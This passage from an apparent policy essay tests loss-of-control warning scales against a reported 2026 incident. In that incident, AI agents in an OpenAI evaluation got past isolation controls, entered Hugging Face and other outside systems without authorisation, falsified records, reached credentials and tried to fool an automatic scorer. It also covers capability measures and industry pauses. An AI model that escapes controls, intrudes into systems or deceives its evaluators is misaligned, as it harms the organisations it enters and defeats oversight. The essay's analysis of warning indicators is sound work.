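| Level and criterion | What happened | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, low: signs only in research or controlled tests | The agents were in an internal evaluation but entered another company's live systems | Only if the agents' setting matters more than the victim's |
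| 2, medium: isolated production incidents | One evaluation led to the break-in | Yes, if it was a production incident |
| 3, high: two or more indicators in the same system | Agents gained unauthorised access and falsified records | Yes |
| 4, severe: strategic concealment | Agents tried to fool an automatic scorer, and rarely people | Only if deceiving a scorer counts |
| 4, severe: measurable harm | Agents reached some internal data and several credentials | Depends on how much harm is enough |
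| 4, severe: acting outside limits and undermining safety mechanisms | Agents got past controls meant to isolate them | Yes |
| 5, emergency: successfully pursuing misaligned goals, with cascading effects | Agents affected OpenAI's own systems and several outside ones | Depends on what "cascading" means |

The first problem is the word "production", which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not define. Engineers apply it to systems in live use. The model mainly responsible was an internal one under test, which suggests level 1. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as affecting its production infrastructure, which rules out level 1.

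The number of incidents is also unclear. Axios reports that the agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and an account on another service. An assessor could count this as one incident with several victims or as several incidents with a consistent pattern. The second reading points to level 3.

As with the deleted database, the level depends on how an assessor reads "and/or", which joins the criteria within most levels. If one criterion is enough, the incident reaches level 4, because the agents undermined safety controls. If all are necessary, it doesn't reach level 3, which also requires evidence that the behaviour is growing more frequent or sophisticated across deployments. An assessor who reads "cascading" loosely could choose level 5. The scale also has a threshold beyond which people can no longer restore a system without destructive measures, and no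 public evidence suggests that the incident crossed it.

I think level 4 fits the wording best, but two careful assessors could choose levels three apart. The Pentagon's warning levels also required judgement, but each command had a named office that made that judgement.

The scale would have given little warning when warning was most needed. On 27 June the known signs came from agents inside OpenAI's research environment. Read literally, the scale rates such signs at level 1, "low", and the rating for the same agents' behaviour would have jumped to "severe" about two weeks later. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so signs from research can be the earliest warning of the most serious problems. A better scale would rate a sign partly by what the model could do if nobody stopped it.

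Verma (2026), a co-author of the original scale, wrote *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* after the summer's incidents. She argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

### Two measures at their limits

A list of AI capabilities can give warning only if someone can measure those capabilities. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, METR could estimate only "at least 16 hours". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

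The measure therefore stopped working when it became most relevant. One of RAND's triggers is AI completing software projects that last several weeks. Three working weeks are 120 hours, so METR's tasks are too short to show whether a model has reached that point.

Analysts can extrapolate instead. Going from 16 to 120 hours takes almost three doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, so the increase would take about eight and a half months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put it at about four months, so the increase would take nearly a year. Both estimates assume that the trend will continue, but the indicator was supposed to show whether it would. Longer tasks would fix the problem for a while, but they take longer to build and run.

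The share of AI research done by AI has a different weakness, because companies report their own figures. Anthropic reports that the share of work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. It says it used its own models to help make the ratings. OpenAI and Google have described the extent of their AI use in broader terms, so readers cannot compare the three companies.

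Whether a trigger has been met can also depend on how its terms are defined. RAND's other trigger is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" 26 per cent of the work but at least "collaborates" on more than 90 per cent, as Bodkin and colleagues note. Depending on which figure counts as substantial automation, the company could be well short of the trigger or could have passed it some time ago. A company would prefer the higher figure if it wanted to impress investors and the lower one if it wanted to avoid regulation.

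### The argument that no alarm will sound

Better measures might still not produce agreement. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about advanced AI, described an experiment in which smoke entered a room. People sitting alone usually reported it, but people sitting with others who ignored it mostly did not. He argued that a fire alarm's main function is to let everyone know that they can leave without looking foolish. He expected AI to produce plenty of warning signs, but thought people would always be able to argue about what they meant.

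The events of 2026 partly support him. People with the same detailed evidence about the July incident disagreed about what it showed. One of the incident's investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, offered a middle ground between people who saw mainly an AI alignment problem and people who saw mainly a cybersecurity problem.

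But companies did act without an agreed alarm:

- OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).
- Anthropic, whose models had entered three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, stopped external cyber evaluations and paused riskier parts of its training for several weeks. It announced this in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
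- In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.
- Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported.

Most of these steps followed incidents, and the companies do not appear to have used a published list of warning signs. In February, Anthropic had removed from its own framework a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later it paused some of its work anyway. Amodei's appeal relied partly on a listed indicator, AI's growing ability to build its successors, but he had no agreed threshold to cite.

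A developer's threshold did prompt action in at least one case. OpenAI's safety framework has a "critical" level for hacking ability. In August the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached that level, so it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The Hugging Face incident less than a month earlier had probably made the company more cautious, so the framework may not be the only reason for the pause.

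Yudkowsky's prediction of lasting disagreement has held up better than the pessimistic conclusion that nobody would respond. But the responses were mostly temporary, and he was writing about human-level AI, a larger question than whether some agents broke out of a test. The public agreement between Amodei and Altman also fits the smoke experiment, since people react more easily once someone prominent has done so.

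People could try to build an alarm by agreeing in advance what a sign means and how they will respond to it. But Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which participants were sceptical about setting effective red lines for automated AI research. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to mark. For example, a ban on unauthorised internet access is easy to check but covers only one route to losing control, while a ban on losing control covers every route but is hard to apply before the event.
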